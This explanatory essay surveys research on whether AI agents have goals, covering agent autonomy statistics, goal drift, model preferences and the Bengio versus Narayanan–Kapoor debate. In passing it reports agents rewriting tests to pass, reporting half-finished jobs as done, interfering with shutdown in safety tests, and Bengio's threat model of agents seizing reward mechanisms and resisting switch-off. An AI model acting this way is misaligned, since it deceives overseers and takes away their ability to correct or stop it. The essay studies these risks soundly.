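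In principle, researchers can tell these possibilities apart by changing one part at a time. If a coding agent rewrites its tests only when its instructions describe a lazy programmer, the aim belongs to the character. If it does so only when its saved plan lists passing the tests as the sole objective, the aim comes from the scaffold. If it does so under every description and in every scaffold, but stops when researchers swap in a different model, the best explanation is something the first model learned in training.

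## Do present systems pursue goals, and more so as they become more capable?

A system can have autonomy, goal-directedness or goals of its own without having the others, so the three may grow at different rates. Autonomy is the easiest to measure, because companies record how long their agents run and what people let them do. Researchers can test goal-directedness by giving a model a goal and measuring how well the model pursues it. It is much harder to find out whether a model has goals that nobody gave it.

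### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns quickly became longer. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though that figure then fell somewhat.

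The length of the longest turns rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

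Experienced users also supervise the agent differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent work and step in when they see a problem, rather than check every action in advance.

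People still make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to list the decisions in each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and to about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

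Human attention has become the main limit on agents inside Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Gwern predicted this situation, in which each improvement in the software makes the need for human approval a relatively greater disadvantage.

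### What agents are allowed to do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 widely used agents on a scale of autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes.

| Type of agent | Usual level | Opportunity to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1 to L3 | The agent carries out a set of actions, then waits for the next prompt |
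| Browser agents | L4 to L5 | Users have few chances to steer the agent before it finishes |
| Business agents, once running | L3 to L5 | An event such as a new email can start the agent without anyone present |

Ordinary chat and a long research task can be at opposite ends of this scale within the same product. Autonomy is therefore partly a design choice, which a company can change without making the underlying model more capable.

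Coding agents that work through a command line usually ask before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents ask only before risky steps such as payments. Developers of 20 of the 30 agents documented a way to pause or stop them. Four agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the products, so some of these agents may have controls that their developers never described publicly.

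Data on what agents do are more reassuring. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 73% had some human involvement and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But people were less involved in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in simple ones (87%). These estimates come from a Claude model that classified each action separately, without data on any checks that customers carried out later.

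### Do models use their full ability?

Success at a task is a poor measure of goal-directedness, because a model can fail through lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of skill by comparing a model's result with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

- R is the model's average result.
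- R₀ is the average result of acting at random.
- R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities.

The tasks involved virtual blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to choose two blocks from a set of up to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements contained random errors of about 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm with one measurement and 0.4 cm with the average of four. A model trying to build the tallest tower should therefore measure each block several times.

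The team first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/2, or 75%. A model that measures badly can still score 100% if it does as well as its ability allows.

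Everitt's team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

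The models ranked similarly across four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. The score had little relation to how well the models performed the tasks. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks when that was all it had to do, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. The two highest-scoring models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were among the newest tested, but eight models are too few to establish a trend.

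Developers also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that skips measurements may be balancing the user's goal against these other aims. Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly models pursue the goal in the prompt. They also had to leave out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their own actions, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

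### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent can also drift from its goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other aim. An agent that normally put 80% of its budget into suitable shares but only 60% under this pressure would have a drift score of 0.2.

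All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Agents scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when assigned to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when assigned to minimise emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. They may therefore have been responding to what they thought the firm's stakeholders wanted. The most effective emails appealed to helpfulness, for instance by describing how a change of strategy would benefit pension funds.

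A harder test required the agents to pursue profit for a while as a means to their real goal of lowering emissions, then switch back to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell all the shares left over from the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after only 16 rounds of trading.

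Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased as the number of these replies grew. Agents seem to continue patterns in their earlier actions, even when those patterns no longer serve the goal. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

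*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models resist the original pressure better but remain vulnerable to what is already in their context. Some drifted after reading a record of earlier behaviour that had strayed from the goal. Model families also varied widely in how easily they switched to a new goal. An agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work might therefore adopt that agent's mistaken aim.

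Long tasks expose other weaknesses in recent agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes agents that forget earlier decisions or report half-finished jobs as done. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models and found that the agents often failed on tasks with many interdependent steps.

In a simpler test of persistence, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked agents to collect a set number of valid items from software projects. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex completed many of the tasks with 50 items but only three out of nine in each condition with 100. Part of this drop would be expected even if persistence stayed constant. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of collecting 50 items would have a 36% chance of collecting 100 if the next 50 were equally hard. But the agents often did not check their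 count and continue, as a system that pursued its assigned goal tirelessly would.

### Do models have preferences of their own?

The best-known evidence for goals that nobody assigned comes from Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty. They then tested whether the choices fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number and predicts that the model will choose the outcome with the higher one. The choices of more capable models fitted such a function better.

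Models' preferences also become more consistent as the models become more capable. No utility function can describe the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would form such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, while a model with a perfectly consistent ranking would form none.

Critics point out that these choices can depend on how researchers ask. *Style over Story* (2025) reviews studies in which small changes of wording or order altered the results, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites similar findings, including cycles in models' judgements. Order is easier to handle because researchers can shuffle the options. If a model tends to pick the first option, shuffling cancels out the bias and makes the model look indifferent. Wording is harder to handle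 because no description of an outcome is neutral.

Consistency would also rise with capability if the models had no goals. When asked which of two cities is larger, a more capable model would contradict itself less often because it knows more about cities. Similarly, a model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned what people usually consider good or bad.

Choices with consequences are better evidence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose tasks and then made them carry those tasks out. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models made stronger and more consistent choices, as in the earlier study.

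The team thinks that what developers reward doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since training often rewards tedious work. But models also learn from human writing, in which people complain about such work. A tendency learned from that writing could be real and unintended without being a goal that the model plans to achieve.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, including numbers of lives saved in different countries. Utility functions fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports and translations for imaginary competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. A panel of other models, which were not told what was at stake, judged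 the entries.

| First version | Second version | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks highly | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51% |
| The prompt urges the model to do its best | The prompt does not | 77% |
| The prompt describes the model as "world-class" | The prompt describes it as "skilled" | 61% |
| Winning funds something harmful | The prompt mentions no sponsor | 41% |

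The 51% in the first row is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote better when told to try harder, but not when better writing would bring about outcomes they had consistently chosen. This is strong evidence against treating such choices as a list of a model's goals, but weaker evidence that models have no goals, because a model may not respond to an imaginary sponsor as it would to a real one, and the study did not include the most capable models. The last row shows that consequences can affect a model's work even when it hasn't been told to consider them, though the cause here is probably that developers train models to avoid harm.

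In some safety tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but ambiguous instructions about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown could explain much of this behaviour.

### Do better models fail more consistently?

If models increasingly pursued goals of their own, one would expect their failures to become more systematic, because a system with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models many times on the same tasks and splitting their errors into two parts:

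error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only bias. The team uses "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the error that comes from variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors in the longer attempts were substantially more random.

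Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance).

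Random errors can make up a larger share of all errors without becoming more common. For programming, the team measured error by checking which automatic tests a model's code passed. The next table applies the formula to a single test.

| Chance of passing | Total error | Systematic part (bias²) | Random part (variance) | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
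| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single test, the random share of a model's error always equals its chance of passing. As that chance rises from 50% to 90%, the random and systematic parts of the error both shrink, but the systematic part shrinks faster, so the model is scored as more "incoherent". This effect can't explain the finding about longer attempts, where accuracy was similar. It does mean that better models can have a larger random share and still have fewer accidents of every kind.

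Failures can also be random by this measure and still serve a goal. Suppose a coding agent repairs a program honestly in half of its attempts and rewrites the tests in the other half. Half of the error would count as random, although rewriting the tests is an effective way to pass.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, which they believe their tasks did not involve. They worry that with such training, systematic error would dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would achieve the wrong objective more reliably. Their results are therefore good evidence about mistakes in difficult work, but they do not show that reward hacking will become less systematic.

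Averaging several independent answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged. It has to detect and correct its errors as it goes.

### What a longer time horizon requires

Correcting errors is a form of goal-directedness, and the growth in time horizons suggests that agents have become better at it. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent has a 2% chance of going off course at each one. If it never recovers, it has a 13% chance of finishing on course (0.98^100). If it notices and corrects nine deviations out of ten, lasting deviations fall to 0.2% of steps and its chance of finishing on course rises to 82%. An agent could also improve by making fewer mistakes, but on tasks that take a person days, some mistakes are almost inevitable.

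Part of this steering may happen outside the model. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can process at once, and whether the system keeps information between sessions. A better scaffold can therefore help a system complete tasks with more steps even if the model is no better at retaining its goal.

A long time horizon does not show that a system has goals of its own, because METR supplies the goal and scores only whether the agent achieves it. An agent that follows instructions, one that seeks a high score on any test and one with a hidden aim could all complete the same task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with the wrong objective may behave helpfully because that serves its objective. Good results are therefore weaker evidence of good aims in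 more capable systems.

How long a system can stay on task still matters, because that ability works for any goal, including an unintended one. An unintended goal does little harm if the system loses track of everything after ten minutes, but it could do much more if the system can follow a plan for days.

### Normal technology or a new kind of agent?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without first settling whether it has goals. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies gradually because organisations had to learn how to use them. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends largely on what people let it do.

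On this view, a business will not put an AI system in charge of anything important until the system has proved reliable in less important work. A system that interpreted its instructions in absurd or harmful ways would usually fail while the stakes were low. People can also restrict its access, monitor its actions and build in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models may deceive their testers, but regard this as an engineering problem to work on during development and use. They expect supervising AI to become a larger part of people's jobs.

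Records of agents in use give this view considerable support. Users make most of the planning decisions, irreversible actions are rare, and Anthropic's staff now spend time building tools to monitor their agents. But companies do not always wait for proof of reliability. Staufer and colleagues found published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products. Competition could also lead companies to reduce human supervision before anyone has shown that an agent can work reliably without it.

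Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the danger comes from building general-purpose agents. He and his colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that present training methods could unintentionally produce harmful goals. A model that learns to imitate people may also learn their drive to preserve themselves. One that learns to maximise reward may discover that it can get the most by controlling the reward mechanism, which would give it a reason to stop people from taking back control. Almost any long-term goal, malicious or not, gives an agent some reason to avoid being switched off.

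Outside controls might fail against such an agent because it could plan around them. Bengio's team therefore proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but would not act to bring about any outcome. It could help with research and assess whether another system's proposed action was too dangerous. The proposal revives the idea of AI as a tool, but Bengio, unlike Karnofsky, does not expect developers to build tools by default.

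Experiments on present models give only limited support to the first step of Bengio's argument. Models have consistent preferences that nobody deliberately gave them, and these preferences become more consistent as models become more capable, but the one direct test found that they did not make models work harder. Many failures on long tasks happen because models lose track of the goal, rather than because they pursue it too far. Bengio can reply that his argument concerns more capable systems, and that developers will have trained these weaknesses out of them because customers want agents that finish their work.

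Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on limits continuing to work as agents become more capable, which a good record with weaker agents cannot guarantee. Bengio's case depends on training producing aims that persist across tasks. Researchers could support that claim by finding an aim that nobody requested, that persists when the wording, character or scaffold changes, and that the model pursues even when this makes it worse at its assigned task. The preferences found so far do not meet this standard.
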